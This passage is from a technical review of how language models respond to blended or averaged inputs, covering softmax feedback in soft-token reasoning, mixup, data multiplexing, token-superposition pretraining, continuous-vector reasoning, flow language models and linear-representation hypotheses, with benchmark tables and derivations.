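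Now assume that the network carries the blend perfectly linearly all the way to the logits. The log-odds for the blend are then w Δ_A + (1−w) Δ_B. It helps to replace w with u = 2w − 1, which runs from −1 for pure B to 1 for pure A and is 0 for an even blend. In these terms, the log-odds are b + L u. The softmax turns log-odds ℓ into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives tanh(ℓ/2). The next value of u is therefore

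u′ = tanh((b + L u) / 2)

For small x, tanh(x) is close to x, so with b = 0 and a nearly even blend, each step multiplies u by about L/2. A small majority grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2.

For example, a 70/30 blend has u = 0.4. With L = 4, the next value is tanh(0.8) = 0.66, so A's share rises to 83 per cent. With L = 1, the next value is tanh(0.2) = 0.20, so A's share falls to 60 per cent. The table continues the calculation for blends that start with 70 or 30 per cent of A.

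| Step | L = 4, from 70% | L = 4, from 30% | L = 1, from 70% | L = 1, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 52% | 48% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 51% | 49% |

With L = 4, u settles near 0.96, a share of 98 per cent. With L = 1, the two blends soon become indistinguishable, so the model has lost the original weights even though both tokens are still present. No value of L preserves every blend. With L = 2.12, a 70/30 blend would stay at 70/30, but 60/40 and 90/10 blends would gradually move to 70/30.

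A shared preference for A can turn its minority share of a blend into a majority. With L = 4 and b = 1, a blend that starts at 40 per cent A moves to 55 per cent after one step and 80 per cent after two.

The growth is due to the softmax, which turns averaged logits into a geometric mixture. If the output were the arithmetic mixture instead, the recursion for b = 0 would be

u′ = tanh(L/2) u

The factor tanh(L/2) is always below 1, so a majority could never grow. At L = 4 the factor is 0.96, and a 70/30 blend would still be about 64/36 after ten steps. A model that is linear in this report's sense would therefore avoid runaway growth, but a model that is linear only up to the softmax would not.

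### What L is in practice

Backour measured L in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B on the same 1,000 items as in the single-slot tests. Each item's two components started separate branches, and each branch continued for 50 steps with its own most likely token. Backour averaged the branches' logits outside the network, so only the softmax could distort the weights. In both models, L was mostly above 2 and b was much smaller. Blends that started just above and just below 50 per cent quickly moved to opposite ends.

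An L above 2 is a modest requirement. It means that each branch gives its own next token, on average, more than 7.4 times the probability it gives the other branch's. When b is 0, this is a split of 88 to 12 between the two tokens, and language models are often much more confident than that. The items also tend to have a high L at the start, because Backour selected components with clearly different answers. Two near-synonyms might have a much lower L.

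Backour then divided the logits by a temperature, which divides L by the same number, and started the recursion from 75/25 and 25/75. The two blends moved to opposite ends at low temperatures and merged near 50/50 at high ones. The change occurred at an effective L of about 2, as the formula predicts. The sweep shows that the threshold still holds approximately when L varies from step to step, but it reused the values of L from the earlier runs, so it isn't an independent test of how a model behaves at other temperatures.

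Adjusting the temperature replaces one kind of loss with another. A better correction would have to change with the context. For blends of K tokens, Backour proves that keeping even one set of weights fixed can require at least K − 1 numbers that depend on the context. The proof assumes that small changes in the context can shift the weights in every direction, but Backour did not measure whether they do.

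### Greedy loops and their remedies

Wu and colleagues describe a similar loop in Soft Thinking. They recorded the most heavily weighted token at each step and compared the resulting text with greedy decoding output. The two texts overlapped much more than ordinary sampled text and greedy text did, but the overlap fell as the texts grew longer.

The overlap shows which path the text follows, but not that feedback caused it to follow that path. A majority that grows through feedback would produce this overlap, but so would soft tokens that put nearly all their weight on one token from the start.

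The accuracy figures are also mixed. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

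For the DeepSeek model, Soft Thinking scored about the same as greedy decoding, which fits a greedy loop. For QwQ-32B, Soft Thinking did worse than both greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy behaviour can't explain this, because greedy decoding did slightly better than sampling.

The last column shows the remedy that worked best. Wu and colleagues add random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities, divide by a temperature of 0.5, and apply a softmax to get the weights. With this noise, the chance that a token gets the largest weight equals its predicted probability. If only the token with the largest weight affected the model's output, the result would be ordinary sampling. The noise can therefore break the loop without making the model respond to the blend any more linearly. The small gains over ordinary sampling suggest that the other components contribute something,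 but it's unclear what.

Mixture of Inputs, the method from *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, also draws a token at random and gives it most of the weight. Backour interprets the method as an attempt to keep L low. A simpler explanation is that the random draw, instead of the previous majority, determines which token gets the most weight in the next blend.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Predicted probabilities as weights | Mixture of Inputs |
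|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.9% | 61.0% | 74.2% |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.1% | 47.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.3% | 47.9% | 60.3% |

These figures are averages over four benchmarks. Direct use of the predicted probabilities hurt three of the four models and slightly helped Gemma. The harm was most severe in programming, where Nemotron's score fell from 39.9 to 16.0 per cent.

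Part of the advantage of Mixture of Inputs may come from tuning. On two benchmarks, the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for ordinary sampling but the best of 72 for their own method, which has an extra parameter. The average gain was 2.3 percentage points. On the other two, they used fixed settings, and the gain was 1.3 points.

*Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026) feeds back much longer runs of soft tokens. Four copies of a model each generate a block of 384, take one another's blocks as input, and generate new ones for up to 16 rounds. Each copy then writes a solution in ordinary text, and the majority answer becomes the final one. With Qwen3-8B, the method solved 94.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems, against 5.5 per cent for Soft Thinking and 96.5 per cent for a debate in ordinary text.

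The comparison with Soft Thinking is hard to interpret because Soft Thinking's scores vary within the paper. On a harder set of maths problems, the same model scored 23.2 per cent in one table and 57.2 per cent in another. Each copy in Stream of Belief also receives the problem as ordinary text before it generates its solution. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model used more than the leading token at each position. Yao and colleagues also didn't test linearity.

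### Two whole texts at once

No published experiment appears to have averaged two unrelated texts at every position and compared the full next-token distribution with the average of the distributions for each text alone. Several methods blend whole texts, but for other purposes.

The closest work is a method for generating training data. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) takes two maths problems, scales each token's embedding by an attention weight, pads the shorter problem with zeros, and averages the two sets of embeddings. It then prompts the model to copy or rephrase the result. A larger model receives this output together with both original problems and writes a new problem.

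Models trained on the new problems improved more than models trained on problems from randomly chosen examples. With 500 problems, for example, Mistral 7B reached 62 per cent on a maths benchmark, compared with 35 per cent for the random method. But the larger model could have written good problems from the two originals even if the copy was gibberish. Jayaraman and colleagues also chose their originals differently from the random method, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the blend.

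*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* stretched and averaged dozens of differently worded instructions for the same task. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the blend raised average accuracy on five sentiment benchmarks from 79.1 to 81.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B, and by 2.6 and 3.9 percentage points for two other models. Accuracy fell for all three models on the one benchmark with six emotions.

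All the instructions in a blend specify the same task, so their separate outputs should mostly agree. The baseline is the average accuracy of single instructions, but a linearity test needs to compare the blend with the average of the probabilities from running each instruction separately. That averaging might also raise accuracy.

Outside text generation, *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) gives a robot-control model a position-by-position blend of two task prompts and gradually shifts the weight from one to the other as the robot moves. *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (2026) blends prompts for image generators. It first matches tokens with similar embeddings, because corresponding words may be at different positions in the two prompts. This matching would complicate a linearity test, since each matched vector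 is itself a weighted sum of several token embeddings.

### A direct test for whole texts

A direct test could begin with pairs of short texts that have the same number of tokens and obvious, different continuations, such as "The capital of France is" and "We eat soup with a". If the model responded linearly, an even blend of the two would give "Paris" and "spoon" about half the probability each.

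The impossibility argument for whole texts applies here, because swapping the last words of "The capital of France is" and "We eat soup with a" gives "The capital of France a" and "We eat soup with is", which have the same even blend. But only the original pair is fluent, and a network could in principle use fluency to separate the two texts, as a listener can separate two voices in one recording. Ordinary training doesn't require this skill, but the argument alone doesn't rule out success on fluent texts.

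Attention is the first place where blending is likely to fail. Heads that always attend to the previous position can work for both texts, because that position is the same in each. Heads that search for particular content have the same problem as the copying head, which mixed in irrelevant words at 50/50 and almost lost the minority text's name at 70/30. The output will probably follow the majority text at 70/30, with some contamination from the other, while an even blend should often produce something neither text predicts.

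The feed-forward blocks may then fail to detect combinations of words. A neuron that responds only when "capital" and "France" are both present may receive too weak a signal when each word is at half strength.

Even if every layer were perfectly linear, the softmax could give a common word such as "the" a higher probability than either "Paris" or "spoon", as it can with token 3 in the three-token example. The researcher should therefore compare the output with the geometric mixture before attributing any difference from the average to the layers.

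A second set of texts could use pairs of sentences that differ in several interchangeable words, so that every combination of those words makes an ordinary sentence. If a pair differs in four words, there are only 16 combinations, so it is practical to run them all and compare the blend's output with both the average output for the two original sentences and the average output for all 16.

### Mixing tasks in ordinary text

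A prompt can also combine several texts without averaging their vectors. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of several tasks in random order, followed by a new question that could belong to any of them. One prompt showed sums with the answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 examples of each, and ended with "91 + 83 →".

Equal weighting would give each of the four correct answers 25 per cent, but for one such prompt Llama-3 70B gave them 52, 22, 13 and 11 per cent. Across four sets of tasks, Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B all spread substantial probability over at least two tasks, though often very unequally. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case, all three models gave the last-letter answers almost no probability.

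This shows that a model can divide probability between tasks in a single next-token distribution, so one-sided answers to blends aren't simply due to an inability to do so. But it isn't evidence of linearity, because the examples occupy separate positions and attention can access each one intact. In a blend, the model would have to recover the separate texts from their average.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained only one task. When they mixed two tasks in a prompt, its output probabilities roughly matched the proportions of the examples. The model seems to have learned something closer to counting examples than to working out which single task a prompt contains. By contrast, a reader who assumed that each prompt had one task, and that 5 per cent of its examples mistakenly gave the other task's answer, would favour the first task by about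 130,000 to 1 after seeing 12 examples of it and 8 of the other.

One of their experiments compares mixing examples in the prompt with blending vectors inside the model. For each of two tasks, they extracted a task vector, a hidden state that encodes what the examples demonstrate, and inserted a weighted average of the two vectors into Llama-3 8B. The model again divided its probability between the two tasks, but the probabilities followed the weights less linearly than when the examples themselves were mixed, and more probability went to irrelevant answers.

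Larger Qwen-1.5 models matched the proportions of the examples better than smaller ones did. Xiong and colleagues measured this using a KL divergence with the model's output as its first argument, so ignoring a task adds only a small penalty. A model that spread its probability evenly over five of six equally common tasks would score only 0.18 nats.

Two later papers, both from 2025, address related questions, though neither is a direct follow-up. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* compares trained models with two ideal Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training and one whose prior covers the wider range they came from. *Spectrum Tuning* trains models on descriptions and randomly ordered examples of tasks with many valid outputs, so that they learn to match the whole distribution of outputs. Such training might correct the uneven proportions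 that Xiong and colleagues found.

The mixture rarely lasts beyond the first token of the answer. Once the model has written a French word, it continues in French, which is the correct way to continue the text so far. Xiong and colleagues suggest that Superposed Decoding could keep several tasks going, but this would require feeding the model a blend of the different first tokens. A French number word and a number in digits have very different continuations, so L would probably be well above 2, and the output would soon follow only one of the tasks.

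## Models trained to take blended inputs

Ordinary training never includes blended inputs, so the collapse and steep transitions described so far could come from a lack of training on blends rather than a limit of the transformer design. Several groups have trained networks on blends, which helps to separate these explanations, but most trained them to produce something other than the average of the separate outputs.

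### Mixup

The earliest direct attempt to train for linearity concerned classifiers. The method in *mixup* (2017) averages two training examples and pairs the result with the same average of their labels:

x = λ x_i + (1−λ) x_j

y = λ y_i + (1−λ) y_j

One training method blends pairs of examples and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70 per cent cat photo and 30 per cent dog photo gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". It aims to make networks behave in a simple, linear way between training examples. The method also reduced memorisation of wrong labels and made networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors.

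Networks trained on blended inputs are trained toward an arithmetic mixture, because the loss on a blend is lowest when their probabilities equal the label's shares. *Position* (2026) instead proposes checking whether the logits of these networks vary roughly linearly with λ. The two properties conflict when a network is confident. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for each photo alone, linear logits, which produce the geometric mixture, would give "cat" a probability of 0.86 for the 70 to 30 blend, while the arithmetic mixture would give it 0.70.

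Mixup can also give contradictory labels to the same input when different blends produce it. Suppose three training examples are evenly spaced on a line, with a cat at each end and a dog in the middle. An even blend of the two cats is identical to the dog but is labelled "cat". *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives an example in which mixup fails to minimise the error on the original data, and proves that it succeeds under mild conditions.

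Words can't be averaged directly, so mixup on text has to blend embeddings or hidden states. For next-token prediction, one could blend contexts A and B with weights w and 1 − w, and give the same weights in the target to the tokens that actually followed them. Over a large amount of text, the best possible output would be the arithmetic mixture of the two true next-token distributions, as long as A and B can be identified from the blend. They may not be identifiable from an even blend of whole texts, as the example of the four reviews showed, and the best output is then an average over all the pairs that could have produced the blend. A blend in a single slot rarely has this problem, so training on such blends could directly reward a linear response.

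### A separate transformation for each text

Data multiplexing processes several texts in one run and returns a separate answer for each. In *DataMUX*, Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to do this with up to 40 texts.

A plain average is the same whatever the order of its inputs, so a network that receives (A + B)/2 has no way to determine whether its first answer should be about A or B. When Murahari and colleagues averaged N images of handwritten digits without transforming them first, accuracy fell to roughly 1/N, which is about what a network would score if it recognised every digit but assigned the digits to the outputs at random.

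The order of the two texts doesn't matter for an even arithmetic mixture, since the average of their outputs is the same either way. The important information is which words occurred together, and a plain average of whole texts loses that too.

Multiplexing preserves both kinds of information by transforming each text before averaging:

x = (1/N) Σ φ_i(x_i)

The transformation φ_i applies to every token of the text in stream i, the i-th place in the blend. It is either a random rotation or an entry-by-entry multiplication by a fixed list of random numbers. With 768 entries per vector, the transformations give even the same word in two different streams nearly perpendicular vectors.

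In the review example, the second position now holds φ_1(good) + φ_2(bad) for the pair "not good" and "very bad", and φ_1(bad) + φ_2(good) for the pair "not bad" and "very good". These inputs differ, so the earlier proof that some error is unavoidable no longer applies.

The transformer keeps its usual design. After the last layer, a small additional network takes the output vector and a vector that identifies stream i, and returns a vector for text i. The same classifier then makes the predictions for all the streams.

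Murahari and colleagues first had to train the transformers to recover the original tokens from the blend, because training on the final task alone wasn't enough. The transformers recovered the tokens with nearly 100 per cent accuracy for up to 20 texts.

The paper's accuracy figures are less consistent for harder tasks. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy falls by less than 4 per cent with 40 texts according to the abstract, but by 10 to 15 per cent according to the results section. The baseline was also weak, apparently a transformer without language-model pretraining.

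*MUX-PLMs* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with BERT, a widely used pretrained model from 2018, and found a gap of 25 points with only two texts. Pretraining on multiplexed text closed most of that gap. The resulting model, MUX-BERT, was trained first to recover tokens, then to predict masked words, and finally to do the task. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a collection of sentence-level tests, and on two tasks that label individual words.

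| Texts per run | MUX-BERT, GLUE | MUX-BERT, word labels | 2022 method, GLUE | 2022 method, word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BERT) | 85.4 | 95.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 82.5 | 95.2 | 60.4 | 81.4 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 93.6 | 59.7 | 81.3 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 91.6 | 58.1 | 79.7 |

With ten texts blended into each input, MUX-BERT runs almost ten times as fast as BERT and scores 7.6 points lower on GLUE. Transformer layers can therefore process several unrelated texts at once without collapsing onto one of them, given a suitable encoding and enough training. The architecture alone can't explain why ordinary models collapse onto one text.

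It is less clear how attention handles the blend, since each head has only one attention pattern for all the texts. The 2022 paper includes a theoretical construction in which each text occupies its own set of directions, so queries from one text don't match keys from another and the cross terms vanish. The remaining scores still add up across texts, unless a head uses only one text. But models with two heads per layer, too few to give each text its own head, recovered the tokens of up to 20 texts and did about as well as models with twelve. Murahari and colleagues acknowledge that their construction doesn't fully explain what the models learn.

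*RevMUX* (2024) keeps a pretrained language model fixed and trains only the parts added around it. Good results from this method would suggest that pretrained layers can already process several texts at once, and that plain averaging is the wrong way to combine them.

If the answer for each text exactly matched the one from an ordinary run of that text, averaging the answers would give the arithmetic mixture. But the averaging would happen outside the network, after the texts had been separated. The published accuracy scores also can't establish an exact match, because two equally accurate models can give different probabilities.

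Some evidence suggests that the answers don't match exactly. With 40 texts, accuracy on MNLI varied by about 10 points between streams, so the answer depends on which stream a text occupies. Murahari and colleagues also put the same text into all five streams of MUX-BERT and combined the five predictions, which raised accuracy on MNLI from 77.2 to 78.8 per cent. Combining them would have made no difference if neither the stream nor the accompanying texts affected an answer.

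### Pretraining on averaged tokens

Blends can also make pretraining cheaper. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, divide ordinary text into groups of consecutive tokens, average the embeddings in each group, and give the model one vector per group. The model has to predict the tokens of the next group, in any order. With groups of size s, the loss is the average of the s ordinary losses:

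loss = −(1/s) Σ log p(y_k)

where y_1 to y_s are the tokens of the next group. After this phase, which works best when it takes up about 20 to 40 per cent of the training steps, the same model returns to single tokens and next-token prediction. Since each vector covers s tokens, a step in the first phase processes s times as much text for the same amount of computation.

The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model. In the blended runs, 6,000 of the 20,000 steps used groups of six.

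| Training | Tokens of text | GPU hours | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20,000 steps | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
| Ordinary, 36,000 steps | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| Ordinary, 50,000 steps | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |
| Blended, then ordinary | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| Blended, then ordinary with new embeddings and output layer | 105 billion | 247 | 2.938 |

With the same computation, training with a blended phase gave a loss 0.13 lower than ordinary training. Ordinary training needed about 1.8 times as many GPU hours to reach the same loss. But blended training used more text, and ordinary training on the same 105 billion tokens gave a better model. In a larger test, a 10-billion-parameter model trained first on groups of 16 reached a slightly lower loss than an ordinarily trained one (2.236 against 2.252) in 39 per cent of the GPU hours, but used about twice as much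 text. Peng and colleagues learned after finishing their work that Shao and colleagues had already published nearly the same method, called patch-level training.

The last row of the table suggests that the layers process blended and ordinary inputs in related ways, because what they learned from averages helped with single tokens only while the embeddings stayed the same. When Peng and colleagues replaced the embeddings and the output layer with random ones between the phases, the benefit disappeared and the model ended up worse than one trained on single tokens throughout.

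Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the output for a blend equals the average of the separate outputs, and their training objective rewards a different output. If the group "New York" precedes the group "City Hall", the target is half "City" and half "Hall". Given each token separately, a model might predict "York" after "New" and "City" after "York", so the average of the separate outputs would put half the probability on "York", which is already in the input. The target averages the tokens in the next group, while linearity requires averaging the predictions made from each token in the current group. A blend in this method also means that all its tokens occurred, whereas averaging the outputs suits a blend that means one of them did.

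Training on groups could still change how a model responds to a blend in a single slot. One could check this by running the slot test on a checkpoint saved just before training returned to single tokens and on the finished model. Comparing the results would show whether the 14,000 steps of ordinary training undo any effect.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some models replace written reasoning steps with vectors. In Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, the final hidden state at one step becomes the input at the next. That vector need not be a weighted average of token embeddings, so it is a blend only in a loose sense. Researchers hope it can represent several possible next steps at once.

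Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut on puzzles with made-up categories. In one puzzle, every dax might be a wug, every dax a zug and every wug a blicket, and the solver has to decide whether Rex the dax is a blicket or a gorple. This requires following a chain of links from one category to the next, and some links don't lead to the answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned four pretrained models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the vector steps afterwards lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent in the smallest SmolLM2 model, and GPT-2 stayed at 99.0 per cent. When they applied GPT-2's output layer to the vectors, the final answer already dominated the predictions at the first step. The model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question, so it did not have to keep track of alternatives.

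Small models trained from scratch, on a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, behaved differently.

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vector steps | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Without vector steps | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

The fall to 13.8 per cent overstates how much information the vectors carry. If the simplified puzzles also offer two answers, guessing between them would score about 50 per cent, so removing the vectors must also have disrupted the model in some other way. That is plausible because the model always had these steps in training. The result also varies between training runs. Over three runs with different random seeds, the two-layer model averaged 96.0 per cent with the vectors and 30.9 per cent without them.

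The contents of the vectors are better evidence that these models keep several candidates. At the intermediate steps, the correct next category had the highest probability, but other categories one link away also had substantial probability.

Training from scratch doesn't guarantee this behaviour. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also compared models of about 15 million parameters each, making the deeper ones narrower. A 12-layer model with 320 dimensions scored 72.4 per cent with the vector steps and 70.0 per cent without, so it barely used them. But two-layer models that had first learned to write out their reasoning in ordinary tokens still kept several candidates after they switched to vectors. Earlier training on ordinary tokens therefore doesn't always prevent this, though these models were trained on far less text than GPT-2.

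Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention two other ways to train the continuous steps, but they tested neither. Butt and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning and roughly match written reasoning on maths benchmarks. Deng and colleagues (2025) say that their training scheme lets a language model hold several candidates at once.

### Several candidates without an average

A model can carry several candidates at once and still not return the average of their separate outputs. For example, Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can use continuous states to determine whether one node of a graph can be reached from another. After c steps, the state is an equally weighted sum of the vectors for all the nodes within c links of the start. At each step, attention finds the links that leave these nodes and adds the nodes at the other end. The state therefore records which nodes the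 search has reached, but not the path to each one.

Suppose the state contains nodes X and Y in equal parts. X links to P and Q, and Y links only to Q. The table shows each node's share of the next state.

| Current state | X | Y | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Y alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| X and Y together, in the construction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

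A linear response would give Q the largest share because both X and Y lead to it. The construction gives every node the same share, however many paths reach it, so a network that implemented it perfectly would fail a linearity test. Equal shares are more useful for a search, and resetting the weights at each step prevents a majority from growing out of control, as it does when a model feeds its own probabilities back.

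Flow language models train on blends more directly. In *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*, Bai, Izermine and colleagues (2026) represent each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. They mix this vector with random noise and train the network to identify the original token. To solve a puzzle, the network starts from pure noise and gradually moves the vector at every position towards the network's current prediction. Apart from the remaining noise, the vectors are always a weighted average of candidate answers.

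These networks use information about alternatives as well as the leading candidate. When Bai and colleagues removed that information from an intermediate state, the network was less likely to recover the correct solution. A flow model solved 95.9 per cent of medium-sized mazes in a single step, while models that keep only one token per position between steps solved at most 52.6 per cent. The advantage depends on the number of steps. With 512 steps, the flow model solved 92.9 per cent of the largest mazes, while the best other method solved 99.1 per cent.

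Even so, this training rewards a nonlinear response. The loss is lowest when the output equals the probability that each token was the original one, given the noisy vector. Let t be the token's share of the mixture and 1 − t the share of the noise, which has a standard normal distribution. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely beforehand, other positions give no evidence about them, and the network receives t times a blend with weight w on A. By Bayes' rule, the ideal log-odds of A over B are

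t² (2w − 1) / (1 − t)²

For a 70 to 30 blend, the ideal probability of A relative to B is 0.60 at t = 0.5 and 0.998 at t = 0.8. The arithmetic mixture would give 0.70 in both cases. As the noise decreases, the ideal response approaches an abrupt switch at w = 0.5, because every nearly noise-free vector in training comes from a single token.

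## What a positive or negative result says about model internals

Researchers can mean at least four different things when they call a language model linear. Blending inputs tests only one of them, and a model that fails the test can still be linear in the other senses.

### Four claims about linearity

| Claim | What a test compares |
|---|---|
| Outputs are linear in inputs | The output for a blend, and the average of the separate outputs |
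| Features are directions | Internal states for ordinary texts that differ in one feature |
| The network is nearly linear close to a given input | The outputs before and after a small change to that input |
| Outputs for different prompts are linearly related | The separate outputs for many ordinary prompts |

The claim about features applies only to the step from features to internal state, because Elhage and colleagues expect the features themselves to be nonlinear functions of the text. Researchers usually look for feature directions with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the state's entries that they fit to predict some property of the text.

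A small example shows how features can be directions while a blend collapses. Suppose one layer stores "hot" and "cold" along two perpendicular directions, so that "lava" has the values (1, 0) and "fridge" has (0, 1). A 70 to 30 blend has the values (0.7, 0.3), and a probe reads both exactly. The next layer passes each value x through a pair of ReLU neurons:

r(x) = ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5)

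This function is 0 for values up to 0.45 and 1 for values of 0.55 or more, and it rises steeply in between. The blend comes out as (1, 0), the same as pure lava. Both features are directions before and after this layer, yet the layer sets the fridge feature to 0 in every blend where the fridge's share is 45 per cent or less.

The same layer is also exactly linear near lava, because r is constant there. Any smooth network is nearly linear over a small enough range, so the claim about nearby inputs is informative only if it states the range. An exact linear map for a single input, like those Golden computes, doesn't cover even a small range around that input.

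### The "secretly (almost) linear" hypothesis

Beren Millidge's essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023) collects circumstantial evidence for linearity. Linear probes work fairly well, the logit lens gives sensible results, and researchers can often remove a concept from a model by deleting a few directions. People have also merged different models by averaging their weights. Millidge argues that if networks are mostly linear inside, simple linear methods might let us understand and control them to a large extent.

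One reader replied that the claim was easy to check and probably wrong. They suggested comparing f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y) on an image classifier and judging the difference against the distance between outputs for unrelated images. Averages would make a fairer test than sums, as in the temperature example.

Another reader suggested that the hypothesis was about features, not the network's overall behaviour. Millidge agreed, and called linearity of the map from input to output "clearly false". Under the clarified hypothesis, a network encodes its input nonlinearly into an internal space, where one can add and scale features, and then decodes the result nonlinearly. Millidge's uncalibrated guess was that the feature representations are about 90 per cent linear.

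A negative result on blended inputs therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the supporting evidence has weaknesses too. Merging averages the models' weights, which is different from averaging inputs or features. The essay also concedes that people may keep finding linear features because those are the only ones they can detect.

Adding features can steer a model successfully even when the result fails a linearity test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who" and rotated an early state towards different feature directions. The model wrote about a man who had no money for food when given a poverty direction, a girl with earrings when given a female direction, and a homeless woman when given both. The combination produced a character who was both poor and female, whereas in an average of the separate outputs, about half the texts would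 follow each direction. These are single samples, but they show why successful steering with combined features isn't evidence that outputs average.

### Why training might produce feature directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two explanations for feature directions. They assume that yes-or-no concepts determine the next token. The text so far fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

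Their explanation from log-odds starts from the softmax. If f(x) is the final state and g(y) is the output vector of token y, then

log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

and the same holds for "man" and "woman". Suppose the model has learned that the odds of male over female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

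f(x) · [(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))] = 0

for all those contexts. The two difference vectors can then differ only in directions that the contexts don't use, so gender has a single direction in the rest of the space. The assumption is strict. It holds if the concepts are independent of one another, which they often aren't in real text.

The other explanation doesn't depend on equal odds. Some contexts completely determine gender. If the gender is male, the model should give "queen" zero probability relative to "king". A softmax output can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, all the difference vectors for one concept converge to the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between them was 0.97 or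 more. In Llama 2, difference vectors for the same concept were also aligned, and those for different concepts were almost perpendicular.

Neither explanation covers blended inputs. In the theory, a lookup table gives each context its final state, with no attention or feed-forward blocks. Averaging two of these final states would produce the geometric mixture, as in any softmax model. But a real transformer computes its final states with many nonlinear layers, which can distort a blend even if the final states for ordinary texts are neatly arranged.

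### Linear relations between the outputs for different prompts

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) studies a large table of logits. Each row is the beginning of a text, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the beginning followed by the continuation. The size of the model's final state limits the rank of a table with one column per next token, but this limit doesn't apply to longer continuations.

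The larger tables were still close to low rank. Their singular values measure how much each further independent pattern contributes, and the i-th value was roughly proportional to i^−α, with α about 0.54 for OLMo-7B. If α is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns can approximate a table of any size to a given accuracy, whereas below 0.5 the number needed grows with the table.

A low rank means that some rows are nearly weighted sums of others. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a text without showing the model its beginning during generation. They first ran the model on that beginning with various other continuations, to find weights that expressed its row in terms of other rows. To generate each token, they ran OLMo-1B on each of the other beginnings followed by the words written so far, took the weighted sum of the logits, applied the softmax and sampled from the result.

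| Method | Total KL divergence from the real model over 15 tokens |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum over other Wikipedia extracts | 2.85 |
| Weighted sum over scrambled, meaningless text | 4.95 |
| An earlier training checkpoint of the same model | about 6.5 |
| The same model with only a few tokens of context | about 17.7 |

This result is striking, but it involves no blended inputs. The model reads ordinary token sequences one at a time, and the researchers combine its outputs afterwards. A model's table could have a very low rank even if the model collapses completely on blends. Suppose a model sorts every beginning into one of two groups and treats all members of a group alike. Its table has only two different rows, so the rank is at most 2, even if the model switches abruptly from one group to the other in the middle of a blend.

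Training also seems to strengthen the low-rank structure while making responses to blends less linear. OLMo-1B had an α of only 0.37 before training, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training. Janiak and colleagues found that responses to blends were closest to linear in untrained networks.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model with an exactly low-rank table is equivalent to a simpler model that keeps a single state vector, multiplies it by a matrix for each token it reads, and applies a softmax to get its predictions. If two tokens were blended in the simpler model by averaging their matrices, the logits for any continuation would be exact averages of the logits for the separate tokens. But a transformer with the same outputs on ordinary text may process an averaged embedding differently.

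### What a positive result would allow

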